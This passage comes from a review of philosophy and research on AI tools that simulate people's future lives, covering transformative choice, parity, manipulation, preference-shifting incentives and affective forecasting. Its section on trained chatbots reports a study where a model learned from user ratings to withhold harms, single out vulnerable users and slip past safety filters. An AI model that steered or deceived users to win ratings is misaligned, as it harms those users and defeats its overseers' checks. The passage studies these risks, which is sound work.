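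The system could also generalise from her life alone. It might find, for example, that whenever she wrote more warmly about one option than another, she came to value it more. This pattern reflects her own values, but none of those earlier options was parenthood. If she can't know the value of parenthood in advance, her warm messages about it may be a poor guide. Villiger concludes that a prediction can reflect how similar people valued parenthood, or how she valued other things, but not how she herself values parenthood. He also asks what she should do if the two sources disagree.

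This shows that the evidence is indirect, but indirect evidence can still be good, as when a doctor bases a prognosis on other patients. Developers could study how people's attitudes before parenthood related to their experience of it, and apply the pattern to the user's attitudes. If the two sources disagreed, developers could check which had been more accurate for earlier users. Villiger's stronger point is that the user can't learn from a prediction why she would value parenthood. Paul made the same objection with the example of the blind man and the colour green, and making predictions more accurate would not answer it.

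Villiger next supposes that the predictions are accurate and asks whether AI could make the user's future self less alien to her. Developers might create a digital twin by training a language model further on her personal data, then alter the twin to reflect how parenthood would change her values. She might get to know the person she would become by talking to this "digital twin plus parenthood". Villiger objects that the twin only mimics someone who has become a parent. He sees no reason why it would help her more than a real parent who used to be like her. How parenthood would change her also depends on the particular child, about whom the system can have no information in advance.

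Whether the twin's lack of experience matters depends on what the user wants from it. Paul grants that a perfect physical duplicate of the woman, one that had lived through parenthood, could tell her what values to assign, but thinks its account probably wouldn't teach her what parenthood is like. A twin that gave the same values would be just as useful for calculating expected value, even if it had experienced nothing. But developers could check its answers only against the reports of real parents, so it would be, at best, a personalised summary of testimony. Unlike a friend, it could draw on thousands of parents, but a friend can answer from memory questions that no survey covered.

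The last obstacle concerns the weight of present and future values. Villiger regards this as a question about how one ought to choose, which no prediction can answer. For the woman choosing between medicine and engineering, medicine was worth 6.33 by her present weights and 6.87 by the weights she would have in each life. Assume that engineering is worth 6.5 either way, and let λ be the share of the decision that she gives to her future values:

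V(medicine) = (1 − λ) × 6.33 + λ × 6.87

Medicine is the better choice if λ is above about 0.31. Simulating more lives would make the estimates of 6.33 and 6.87 more accurate, but it would not help her determine what λ should be. Philosophers, including Richard Pettigrew, have proposed different answers.

The problem arises only when the best option depends on λ. If medicine had been worth 6.6 by her present weights, it would have been the better choice whatever λ was, and a simulation that showed this would have been enough for her to decide. A simulator could at least show users whether their best option depends on λ.

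Villiger concludes that AI cannot enable people to make transformative choices rationally. Register and colleagues claim only that digital life models could improve on unaided imagination. The disagreement depends mainly on whether other people's reports can support rough estimates of value. If they can, as the Mystery Closet suggests, a prospective parent already has some basis for reasoning, and a better forecast would help her as it would in any other uncertain choice. Villiger's conclusion is therefore too strong for cases where rough estimates are enough and λ makes no difference. It is more convincing where the options are close, or where the person's present and future values favour different options.

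### Options on a par

Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, doubts that the cases Paul and Ullmann-Margalit describe raise any difficulty for standard theories of rational choice. She thinks strictly epistemically transformative experiences are very rare, because people can know in advance what most experiences are like. She is more interested in choices in which the act of choosing transforms the person. When a Hollywood plastic surgeon gives up her wealth to volunteer as a doctor in a war zone, the decision may change who she is before she has experienced anything there.

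Chang's account of hard choices depends on the idea that two options can be on a par, meaning they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Villiger's example is a choice between becoming a physician, which represents the value of helping others, and becoming a philosopher, which represents the pursuit of truth.

The small-improvement argument supports this idea. Suppose someone has thought carefully about the two careers and judges that neither is better. If they were exactly equal in value, any improvement to one would make it the better choice. Now add $500 a year to the physician's salary. The medical career is slightly better than it was, but someone torn between medicine and philosophy would probably not regard $500 as settling the matter. In symbols:

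If V(physician) = V(philosopher) and V(physician + $500) > V(physician), then V(physician + $500) > V(philosopher).

She accepts that the extra money improves the medical career but denies that it makes medicine better than philosophy, so the two careers were not equal to begin with.

The argument relies on her judgement that neither career is better, but that judgement has other possible explanations. As Villiger notes, she may not know which is better, and someone that uncertain would not expect $500 to decide it. "Better" may be a vague word with borderline cases, as "bald" is. Or the two values may be impossible to compare. Chang holds instead that the careers are comparable, because they matter to a similar degree, but differ too much in kind for indifference to be the right response.

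Ignorance is the most important rival explanation because a good simulation could remove it. If fair and detailed previews of both careers lead most users to a firm ranking, many of them probably lacked information before. If users remain torn, and small improvements to either career still don't settle the choice, parity or vagueness becomes more likely. According to Science News, Chang accepts that fear and uncertainty contribute to hard choices but denies that they are the central issue. The magazine also cites a 2025 study that found people struggle most when choosing between conflicting core values. This fits her view, although people could also be ignorant about how such conflicts would turn out.

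The weighted model can represent parity if a person's values fix only a range for each weight. Suppose the woman's values allow any weight on money from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest on meaning. As in the earlier example, option A (8 on money, 4 on meaning) loses to option B (5 and 7) when money's weight is 0.4 and beats it when the weight is 0.6. Raising A's money score to 8.2 improves it at every weight, but it still loses at 0.4, by 5.68 to 6.2. A simulator that gave her a single score for each option would make one look better and hide the fact that the ranking depends on the weight. Defenders of vagueness could use the same model, so it doesn't show that Chang's explanation is right.

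### Committing with the help of AI

When options are on a par, Chang thinks a person can drift or commit. Someone who drifts into medicine chooses it without endorsing any particular feature of it. Someone who commits endorses a feature, such as taking responsibility for other people's well-being, and so creates a new reason to choose medicine. Nobody can create a reason to jump off a cliff by choosing to jump, and Chang accepts that the power to create reasons has limits. A person has this power when choosing between options on a par because the reasons they already have do not determine which to choose.

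Commitment complicates the distinction between informing people and changing their preferences. If the woman with the range of weights commits to option B, she might settle on a weight of 0.4 for money. She would then have decided something she had left open, without learning a new fact or giving up a weight she previously held. A test that had her choose between stipulated outcomes before and after the simulation could record this as a change of preference, because it wouldn't distinguish a hesitant earlier choice of A from a firm one. Researchers could reduce this problem by letting participants answer that neither outcome is better.

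Villiger thinks AI can help people commit. Discussing the options with it may lead a person to form a reason entirely her own. She may also find a reason in the AI's text and adopt it, such as wanting to pursue truth whether or not it is useful. Villiger holds that language models produce only text, because they don't think, and that the text becomes a reason when a person recognises it as one and adopts it. This is his response to the objection that the AI becomes the author of her decision if she adopts its text. He agrees that she should not ask ChatGPT which career is better and commit to whatever it answers.

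This is a reasonable answer about where the words come from, since people adopt reasons from friends and novels and still make their own decisions. But Villiger's reply depends entirely on endorsement, and he is discussing rational agents. A real user might endorse a reason because it was the only one she heard, or because an older version of herself said it movingly. Hard choices are especially open to such influence because her existing reasons favour neither option, so a small push could decide the matter. Her endorsement would be better evidence of a real commitment if the system had offered her reasons for both careers and she still held to the same one a week later.

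Villiger also warns that AI systems may fail to recognise parity. When tennis and soccer are on a par, someone who commits to tennis will choose it again next time, just as if she had always preferred it, while someone who drifts into tennis may choose soccer next time, just as if she were indifferent. A system that learns only from behaviour can't distinguish parity from preference or indifference, so it may present one career as better when the user could still commit to either. Villiger suggests programming systems to flag possible parity when the values at stake differ in kind, neither dominates the other, and several explanations fit the data equally well.

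According to Science News, one exercise in the chatbot that Chang is developing has people reflect on whether their decision is truly hard. The chatbot also helps them consider whether they can commit to one path over another. Some may find that they are not ready, and Chang thinks the rational choice for them may be to wait.

Waiting is easier for someone considering a change of career than for someone whose application is due on Friday or whose chance of having a child is falling. Someone who waits too long may drift into one of the options without committing to it. The chatbot could also influence what people commit to. A question about what kind of person the user wants to be may bring some answers to mind more readily than others, so Chang would need to check whether different wordings lead people to commit to different paths.

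## The view that simulations steer what people want

Even a well-meaning designer like Chang can influence what users commit to by how they word a question. Critics of persuasive technology worry about this on a larger scale. A woman who talks to a simulation of her older self about medicine may come away wanting to be a doctor because the conversation changed what she cares about, while believing she only learned something. Few of these critics have written about simulated futures. Their arguments come from work on advertising, medical software and chatbots, and some apply to future-self avatars better than others.

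### When influence counts as manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making. A manipulator interferes with how people decide without their noticing, whereas persuasion and coercion are done openly. For example, a manager who wants her sales team to work late can give them reasons, offer overtime pay or threaten to fire them, and in each case they know what she is doing and decide accordingly.

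Two of their examples involve a man who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. In one, his friends parade martinis in front of him. He may give in, but he knows what they are trying to do, so they haven't manipulated him. In the other, friends who want him to stay sober post articles about alcohol and weight gain where he is likely to see them, and he decides not to drink. These friends have manipulated him, even though the articles are true and he agrees that he shouldn't drink.

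The user of a future-self avatar uploaded the photograph and recorded the voice herself, so neither is hidden from her. She may not understand how they affect her, but for Susser and colleagues that alone doesn't make them manipulative. People need only be able to rely on ordinary assumptions about why something is there and roughly how it works. Smokers can guess why a health ministry puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets. If the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the pictures to turn smokers into drinkers, that guess would be wrong and the pictures would be manipulative. By this standard, designers manipulate a user if they deliberately hide something that undermines her ordinary assumptions and this affects her decision. For example, they might hide that they told the model to write only successes. Susser and colleagues also worry more about influence that targets an individual's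 weaknesses, and an avatar built from a user's own account of her hopes could target her more closely than most other tools.

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts most accounts of manipulation into three rough groups. Some philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. If bypassing reason means something like hypnosis, a conversation in which the user asks questions and weighs the answers would rarely count as manipulation, but neither would a guilt trip.

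Others define manipulation as trickery. Robert Noggle holds that manipulators try to move people away from the ideals of believing what is true, wanting what they have reason to want, and feeling emotions that fit the situation. He means these ideals as the manipulator sees them, so a designer who knows that the avatar's account of medicine is too favourable would be manipulating the user, while one who sincerely thinks it fair would not. Anne Barnhill instead judges by the target's real interests, so a sincere designer could still be manipulating the user.

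On a third account, manipulation is pressure short of coercion, as in nagging or emotional blackmail. An avatar could apply such pressure by saying how sad it would be never to have existed. The user would probably notice the pressure and might give in anyway. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), Noggle argues that pressure and trickery are forms of a single phenomenon. Susser and colleagues instead classify open pressure as coercion if the target can't resist it, and as persuasion if the target can resist but gives in for bad reasons. This seems strained, because people who give in to a guilt trip often know exactly what happened and still feel manipulated.

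In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it reveals the person's reasons for doing so. The test is whether the manipulator would have used the method even if it revealed no reasons. An aged face can reveal a reason, since it may remind a 24-year-old that she will one day need a pension. But her doctor avatar and her engineer avatar have the same face and voice, so neither feature gives her a reason to prefer one career to the other. On Klenk's account, designers who clone her voice to help her take both futures seriously might not be manipulating her, but they would be if they did it because users then talk for longer. Klenk accepts that much ordinary selling counts as manipulation on this account, and he doesn't think all manipulation is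 wrong.

### How a predictor gains by changing people

A system might also steer people without anyone intending it to. In *Predicting and Preferring* (2023), Nathaniel Sharadin explains how this could happen with the kind of patient preference predictor that Villiger discusses. Developers train such a model for accuracy, and an inaccurate prediction can be made accurate by changing either the prediction or the world to fit the other. Unlike a weather forecast, which can't make it rain, a prediction about what someone wants can change what she wants if she hears it. Researchers call this performative prediction.

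Suppose a tool predicts the probability that a user will choose medicine, and its developers score it by squared error, which is the squared gap between that probability and the result (1 if she chooses medicine, 0 if she doesn't). Lower scores are better. If she is evenly torn, the most accurate prediction is 50%, which scores 0.25 whatever she does. If the tool instead predicts 80%, and hearing this makes her 80% likely to choose medicine, its expected score is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. The tool scores better by making her less torn than by correctly reporting that she is torn. People who consult simulated futures are usually torn, so changing what they want can improve a predictor's score considerably.

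Villiger applies Sharadin's argument to Netflix in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*. If a viewer only half enjoys a recommended film, the service can recommend a different kind or keep recommending the same kind until she likes it, since people tend to like things more with repeated exposure. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the worry to AI agents that remember their users. Such agents may acquire a hidden incentive to make people's preferences more predictable. The better an agent serves someone's values, the more she will probably trust it, and the more it can then shape those values.

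Sharadin objects to changing patients' preferences as a means to accuracy, not to every prediction that happens to change a patient's mind. In an imaginary dialogue, a doctor offers to show a patient gruesome pictures of surgery because her preference for surgery is lowering the model's accuracy score. A hospital can prevent this by not rewarding doctors for the model's accuracy, but accuracy is all the model is trained for. Sharadin therefore wants developers to show, before they try a model on patients, that it has no incentive to shape preferences. He knew of no method for showing this.

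His argument also requires developers to keep training the model on the choices of people who have heard its predictions. Training only on old records does not reward a model for changing people, so it would not learn to do so. Poonsiriwong and colleagues instructed an existing language model rather than training one on their users' decisions, so the argument applies less to their system than to a commercial version trained on its customers' decisions.

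### A user whose values depend on the system

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe the problem mathematically. Researchers usually model an AI system's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states of the world, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a fixed reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues replace the fixed function with a family of them:

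M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of states of the world and A is the set of actions. Each θ in Θ is a state of mind the user could be in, and R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score a user in that state of mind would give to the step from s to s′ after action a. T gives the joint probability of the next state of the world and the user's next state of mind, so what the system does now can affect how the user scores what it does later.

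In the model, a system influences a user if it changes the probabilities of the courses her state of mind could take, compared with doing nothing. An objective creates an incentive to influence her if every policy that is best by that objective does so. But her state of mind, θ, includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, so a system that truthfully tells her what doctors earn also influences her. The model can't by itself distinguish informing her from changing her preferences.

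An invented example shows what different objectives would reward. The woman choosing between medicine and engineering uses a simulator, then rates her satisfaction with the plan she ends up with. In an honest session, the simulator describes both careers fairly without changing what she cares about, and she rates her plan 6 out of 10. In a steering session, it dwells on the prestige of medicine until she cares much more about status. She rates the resulting plan 8 by her new values, but she would have rated it 4 by her old ones.

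Suppose developers train the system on the ratings that users give at the end, and let q be the share of sessions in which it steers. The average final rating and the average by users' old values are then:

Final rating = 6(1 − q) + 8q = 6 + 2q

Rating by old values = 6(1 − q) + 4q = 6 − 2q

Every increase in q raises the first figure and lowers the second by the same amount. Training favours whatever earns higher ratings, so if the system ever steers by chance, it will learn to steer more often, even if nobody wants users to care about status. The developers see average satisfaction rise from 6 to 8 and conclude that the product has improved.

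Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose. The table applies them to this case, assuming that the woman's values would have stayed the same without the simulator.

| Objective | Ratings that count | Session it favours here | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those of the user as she is at each step | Steering, if she returns often enough | Rewards influence that pays off later |
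| Final reward | Those of the user as she is at the end | Steering | Rewards any influence that ends in high ratings |
| Initial reward | Those of the user as she was at the start | Honest | Can lock in early values |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have given without the system | Honest | Gives up on helping her values improve |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time ratings, with all influence forbidden | Honest, or none if learning counts as influence | Often permits only inaction |
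| Myopic reward | Those for the next step alone | Honest at first | Can still reward tricks such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | Those based on values the designer considers correct | Depends on the values chosen | Someone has to choose them |
| ParetoUD | Those of every state of mind she could reach | Honest or none | Often permits only inaction |

Real-time reward can encourage steering even though the user judges each session by the values she brings to it. She would rate every honest session 6. She would rate the first steering session 4, but every later one 8. The totals are equal at 12 after two sessions, and steering leads by 20 to 18 after three. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases where the user has two possible sets of values and can't return to the first. If influence leads to higher average ratings in the long run, a system that plans far enough ahead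 will have an incentive to use it, however much it lowers ratings at first.

Initial reward has a different fault, which they illustrate with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. A system that maximises reward as measured by his original values will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes. A career simulator that treated a 20-year-old's ambitions as final could make the same mistake.

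ParetoUD is their own proposal. It requires the system's policy π to be at least as good as doing nothing by every set of values the user could come to have:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ in Θ

Among the policies that pass, it selects one that no other passing policy can beat by some values without doing worse by others. In the invented case, suppose the woman would rate her situation 5 without a session, by either set of values. Steering fails because she would rate it only 4 by her old values. The honest session passes by her old values, but if it leads her towards engineering, the status-minded self she may never become might also rate it 4. The honest session then fails too, and the system has to stay silent.

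Designers must therefore either restrict a system to influence that every version of the user would welcome, which may leave it almost nothing to do, or decide which influence is acceptable and risk being wrong. They can't settle this with mathematics alone because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, the same numbers can describe a harmful influence or a desirable one, depending on the situation they represent. Teachers and therapists also change how people judge things, and their students and clients often want them to.

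Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, agree that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction. They argue that influence on preferences is neither bad nor avoidable, so designers should limit it rather than try to eliminate it. Unlike Carroll and colleagues' model, theirs tracks a person's beliefs separately from her preferences. It also separates what the algorithm does from how designers set up the interaction. For an avatar, the algorithm's part would be its replies, and the designers' part would be its face, its voice and the order of the conversations.

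One limit Kanwal and Tran propose is reflective endorsement, which requires that the person, judging by her final preferences, should not much prefer some readily available alternative. The steering session could pass, since she ends up at 8. They would therefore also limit how far a system may shift someone's preferences or beliefs. A strict enough limit would exclude the steering session, but it might also exclude a conversation that helped someone outgrow a shallow ambition. Their proposal is a sketch, and they have not tested it on a working system.

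### Steering in trained chatbots

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on user ratings could produce such behaviour. They repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, made their choice, and then rated the chatbot's later replies. The chatbot learned to leave out the bad consequences, which made users much more likely to go ahead.

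This experiment resembles the invented career case, but the researchers acknowledge that they made it unrealistic. Users who took the harmful action always had a good experience and could reward the chatbot for it. Another language model played the users, so the experiment shows what the chatbot learned to do, but not how real people would respond.

Their most worrying result for personalised tools comes from a therapy setting where only 2% of users were vulnerable. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged harmful behaviour in them, while giving most other users appropriate advice. The career case shows why a developer might miss this. Suppose steering works on 2% of users and annoys the rest, who rate a steering session 5. Steering everyone would lower the average rating from 6 to 5.06, but steering only the 2% would raise it to 6.04.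 A life-story questionnaire could give a simulator many clues about which users are easy to steer.

Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and using other models to filter out bad conversations. Both helped in some settings, but sometimes the chatbot learned subtler manipulation instead. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. The experiment used a small model from 2024, so it provides little evidence of how often today's systems steer people. But the incentive to manipulate comes from the ratings and would remain with a more capable model.

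### Who pays for the simulation

Providers may have their own reasons to steer users. User ratings cost nothing to collect, and satisfied users come back. Some providers also earn more from particular choices. For example, a free career simulator might receive $3,000 from engineering firms for each user they hire, and nothing from medical schools. If 10,000 of its users were torn between the two careers, shifting 5% of them to engineering would bring in $1.5 million. The provider could do this without lying, by giving the engineer avatar warmer memories or putting the conversation with that avatar last.

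Susser and colleagues describe a similar conflict of interest at Uber, which benefits when many drivers are on the road, while drivers earn more per trip when few are. Uber's app told drivers who tried to log off that they were, for example, $10 away from making $330, an arbitrary target that mattered only because people dislike stopping just short of a goal. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a gradual version of this, in which a personalised system shifts what people want in commercially useful directions and then appears to be giving them what they want.

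A simulator secretly funded by employers would count as manipulative on nearly every account, because the provider relies on the user's assumption that her avatar's enthusiasm comes from her own answers. A system that learned from ratings to steer users is harder to classify. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation requires someone who intends the influence to be hidden, and here there may be no such person. Klenk could still blame developers who rewarded high ratings without caring whether the system gave users reasons. The user's values change in the same way in either case, so those who worry about steering can't rely only on the concept of manipulation.

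### Two replies

Defenders of simulation can answer that all advice influences people. A cousin who loves being a doctor will make medicine sound attractive, and no presentation is entirely neutral because, as Velleman points out, the same facts can be represented in many ways. Susser and colleagues accept that all advice influences people, but they hold that a person can be influenced and still be autonomous as long as she treats her own reasons as the authority for what she does.

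Some influence is unavoidable, but that doesn't justify every influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man on a crowded subway train who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door, so that the rival will be late for his interview. Passengers were bound to bump into one another, but that doesn't excuse the push. The push is deliberate, so the example doesn't directly show that developers are at fault when their system learned to steer by itself. But developers choose what to reward, and once they know that final ratings can reward steering, they are responsible for continuing to use those ratings. Unlike the cousin, the system also has a record of which stories worked on thousands of earlier listeners.

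The other reply is that designers can tell users about the influence. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call for explicit disclosure of the simulation's limits. This could be enough on the hidden-influence account, because people who know about an influence can allow for it. Klenk objects that this wrongly puts the burden on users. If manipulation ends when people notice it, the obvious remedy is to educate users, and the companies don't have to change what they do.

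Disclosure also requires somebody to know what to disclose. A company can and should tell users that an employer pays for the service or that every simulated life is a success. But if a system has learned to talk about prestige because it raises ratings among anxious 24-year-olds, its developers may not know. A notice that the avatar is "only a simulation" would be true but wouldn't help. Asking the user to choose between the same stipulated outcomes before and after the session, and showing her any change, would be more useful. If she now gives more weight to status, she could see that and consider whether she agrees with the change.

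### Where the three views part

Register and colleagues' argument depends on simulated lives being more accurate than unaided imagination. Paul thinks even an accurate simulation could not teach a person what the life would be like. For those who worry about steering, accuracy offers little protection, since a system can steer people with carefully chosen truths. Accuracy can even result from steering. Suppose a digital life model tells users they have a 60% chance of becoming doctors, and 60% of them do. The forecast looks well calibrated, but if only 45% would have become doctors without hearing it, the model partly caused the result it predicted. To detect this effect, developers would have to withhold the forecast from some users at random and compare the two groups.

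The views also differ over what has changed when a user switches careers. Supporters of simulation expect her mainly to have better beliefs about the options, and those who follow Brandt would also accept a change in her basic preferences if it came from facing the facts. Chang would add that she may have decided how much weight to give a consideration when her values had left that open. Critics suspect that her basic preferences have shifted for reasons unrelated to the facts.

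Finally, they disagree about which changes a person can accept as her own. One proposal, which *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* takes from Pettigrew, is to give weight to a person's past, present and future values. In the invented case, with λ again as the weight on her future values, the steering session is worth 4(1 − λ) + 8λ, which exceeds the honest session's 6 whenever λ is above one half. But caring a lot about one's future self hardly seems a reason to welcome steering. The formula goes wrong because it leaves out how she came by her new values, so years of caring for patients and ten minutes of flattery could get the same score.

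Register and colleagues would ask whether she can recognise the new values as a legitimate development of who she already is. If she answers after the session, the steering may have produced her answer. She could instead say beforehand which influences she would accept, perhaps unwelcome facts about hospital work but not repeated appeals to prestige. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't represent such wishes directly, because its reward functions score what the system does, not how a person's values change.

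## How well people and AI predict a person's future

Register and colleagues' case for simulation depends on a simulated life being more accurate than the user's own guesses. Otherwise it can't inform her, however strongly it affects her. Psychologists have tested how well people predict their own feelings, and social scientists and computer scientists have tested how well machines predict what happens to people and what they choose.

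### Errors in predicting one's own feelings

Affective forecasting is the prediction of how one will feel about a future event. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting*, people predict very accurately whether an event will feel good or bad. They are worse at judging how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last. The best-known mistake is the impact bias, the tendency to overestimate how much an event will affect one's feelings.

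For *Immune Neglect* (1998), Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues asked 33 assistant professors at the University of Texas at Austin how happy they would be, on a scale from 1 to 7, in the years after winning or failing to win tenure (a permanent post). They compared the answers with the happiness of former assistant professors who had gone through the decision in the previous ten years.

| | Expected with tenure | Expected without tenure | Reported with tenure | Reported without tenure |
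|---|---|---|---|---|
| First five years | 5.90 | 3.42 | 5.24 | 4.71 |
| Years six to ten | 5.65 | 4.97 | 5.82 | 5.23 |

The assistant professors expected tenure to make a difference of 2.48 points in the first five years. Among people who had already received a tenure decision, the difference was 0.53, which could easily have been due to chance. For the later years, the forecasts were about right.

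Only seven of those who replied had failed to get tenure in the previous five years, so Gilbert and colleagues advise caution about this famous result. The forecasts and the reported outcomes also came from different people. Those who would have minded failure most may have worked hardest to avoid it, so the people who failed may have cared least.

To avoid this problem, the researchers followed one group of voters through the 1994 election for governor of Texas. Supporters of the losing candidate expected their happiness to be 4.07 a month later, but it was 5.33. They also expected their opinion of the winner, George W. Bush, to stay at 2.93 out of 7, but it rose to 3.60 before he took office. The researchers reached only 25 voters for the second interview, but the result suggests that people can fail to foresee changes in their opinions as well as their moods.

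Gilbert and colleagues attribute part of the error to "immune neglect". People recover from bad events partly by reinterpreting them, much as the body fights an infection, but they overlook this when they make forecasts. In one experiment, female students applied for a $25 job trying out products. Half believed that a single business student would decide, based on questions that had little to do with the job. The other half believed that three students would hear answers to more relevant questions and reject an applicant only if all three agreed.

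The experimenters then rejected everyone. Both groups had predicted that ten minutes after a rejection they would be about 2 points less happy than when they arrived, on a 10-point scale. The women rejected by the panel were 1.26 points less happy. Those rejected by the single judge were, on average, exactly as happy as when they arrived, presumably because they could tell themselves that the judge knew nothing about them, which helped more than they had foreseen.

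A different mistake, focalism, is to think about one event and forget everything else that will be going on. Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000), in *Focalism*, asked 27 football fans at the University of Virginia how happy they would be after a game two months away. Some fans first estimated how many hours they would spend on classes, meals, studying and other activities on the Monday after the game. The team won. Fans who had not done this exercise had expected to be 1.43 points happier than usual the next day, on a 9-point scale, but were 0.14 points less happy. Fans who had done it had expected to be only 0.08 points happier than usual and were 0.54 points less happy.

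With so few fans, the difference in accuracy between the groups was not statistically significant on the usual test. But another of the studies supports the explanation. On the Mondays and Tuesdays after several games, student football fans wrote down what they had been thinking about that day. Only 3 of their 283 answers mentioned the game.

An avatar in a lab coat with a clinic behind her could encourage focalism by keeping the user's attention on medicine, even though many of a doctor's evenings are much like an engineer's. If the simulations of both careers include memories of coffee on the porch, those memories might have the same effect as the fans' exercise.

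Projection bias is the tendency to assume that one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) asked office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack to receive a week later. Some chose just after lunch, and others chose late in the afternoon, when they were hungry. The snack would arrive at one of the same two times. For late-afternoon delivery, 78% of those who were hungry when they chose picked an unhealthy snack, compared with 56% of those who had just eaten. For delivery after lunch, 42% of the hungry group and 26% of those who had just eaten did so. People made some allowance for how hungry they would be, but not enough.

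Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), who named the bias, express it as a weighted average:

predicted u(c, s) = (1 − α) u(c, s) + α u(c, s′)

Here u(c, s) is how much a person will enjoy c in a future state s, such as being hungry, and s′ is the state they are in now. If α is 0, the forecast is correct, and if α is 1, the person assumes they will always feel as they do today. Someone who uses a career simulator at the end of an exhausting week may overestimate how tired she will be over the next thirty years. An avatar that draws on what she wrote that evening could make the same mistake.

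### When a forecasting error changes a choice

In the weighted model of choice, these mistakes affect the scores, x, and not the weights, so correcting them would count as informing the person. A large forecasting error doesn't always lead to a bad choice, because a person who exaggerates the effect of every option by the same factor still ranks the options correctly. The assistant professors overestimated how much happier tenure would make them, but they were still right to hope for it.

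Exaggeration matters when the undecided woman compares a benefit she has exaggerated with a drawback she has not. Suppose medicine would make her happier than engineering by 0.5 points a year, but the extra training would be as bad for her as losing 1 point a year. If she exaggerates the benefit threefold, she expects 1.5 points and chooses medicine, even though the drawback is larger than the actual benefit.

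Across their studies of romance, tenure and the election, Gilbert and colleagues also found a consistent tendency to overestimate the effects of bad events, but almost none for good events. People may therefore avoid risky options because they expect failure to hurt for longer than it would. A simulator could correct this by showing what life is usually like two years after someone drops out of medical school, but avatars that describe only successful lives can't.

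### The dispute over how researchers asked

In most of this research, people imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general" some time afterwards. Later they report how happy they are in general, and the researchers don't mention the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, suspected that people misunderstand the first question. Someone who has just imagined losing an election may think the researcher wants to know how she will feel about losing. She would then predict her feelings about the loss but later report her general happiness.

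Before the 2008 US presidential election, researchers asked 394 students who favoured Barack Obama or John McCain to predict their happiness if Obama won. Some predicted their happiness in general and others their happiness about the result, but the wording made almost no difference to their predictions. McCain's supporters predicted about 3 on a 9-point scale either way. A few days after Obama's victory, McCain's supporters who reported their happiness about the result were about as unhappy as they had predicted, while those who reported their happiness in general were much happier than they had predicted. The correlation between predicted and actual happiness, which would be 1 for perfect forecasts, was 0.89 for students who reported their happiness about the result and 0.30 for those who reported their happiness in general.

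In a follow-up study, three quarters of the students who answered the general question said they had taken it to mean how they would feel when the result came to mind. Levine and colleagues then tried to prevent this misunderstanding by first asking some students two extra questions, which made it clear that feelings about the grade and happiness in general were different. Without these questions, students who got a lower exam grade than they had expected had predicted a general happiness of 4.42 out of 9 and reported 6.36. With them, students predicted 5.40 and reported 6.03, so the average error was about two thirds smaller.

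The researchers also combined 84 earlier studies with nearly 10,000 participants. People's forecasts were too extreme by 0.80 standard deviations, a large effect, when they reported their general happiness after a delay. The error was 0.37 standard deviations when they reported their feelings about the event after a delay, and close to zero when they reported those feelings immediately.

Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that this analysis left out many studies that contradicted it, misclassified others and included experiments meant to reduce the bias. They calculated that the last two figures should have been 0.53 and 0.50. Levine, Lench and colleagues answered in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013) that general reports after a delay still showed a clearly larger error than the others, even without the studies meant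 to reduce the bias.

A new experiment also measured how quickly feelings fade. People who read a summary of an article about a child's death predicted how bad the full article would make them feel, and their average was 4.92 out of 9. Others read the full article and averaged 4.33 immediately afterwards, which was not significantly different from the prediction. A third group read the article and then watched a neutral video for two minutes before answering, and their average was 2.93.

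Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general happiness. They disagree mainly about how large the error is and whether people make a similar error about their feelings towards the event itself. Someone choosing a career needs to know about both kinds of feeling. A doctor may be proud whenever she thinks about her work, yet spend most of her days thinking about other things. A user who asks her avatar whether it is glad it became a doctor will hear about pride. Asking what happened last Tuesday would give her a better idea of ordinary life, as long as the answer was based on what doctors' days are really like.

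### Asking someone who has been there

Another person's report of an experience can help people predict how much they will enjoy it more than a description can. In *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009), Gilbert, Matthew Killingsworth, Rebecca Eyre and Timothy Wilson had 25 female students predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. According to Time magazine, some of the women saw a photograph of the man and a short profile with his age, height, home town and favourite film, book and song. The others saw only how another woman had rated her own date with him, from 1 to 100. The women who saw the rating made more accurate predictions.

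In a second experiment, 88 students predicted how they would feel about an evaluation by a peer, and the result was similar. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) puts the improvement from using another person's report at 30 to 60 per cent. According to a summary on the grants database Grantome, the researchers later repeated the result in South Korea and found that strangers' reports were as useful as friends'.

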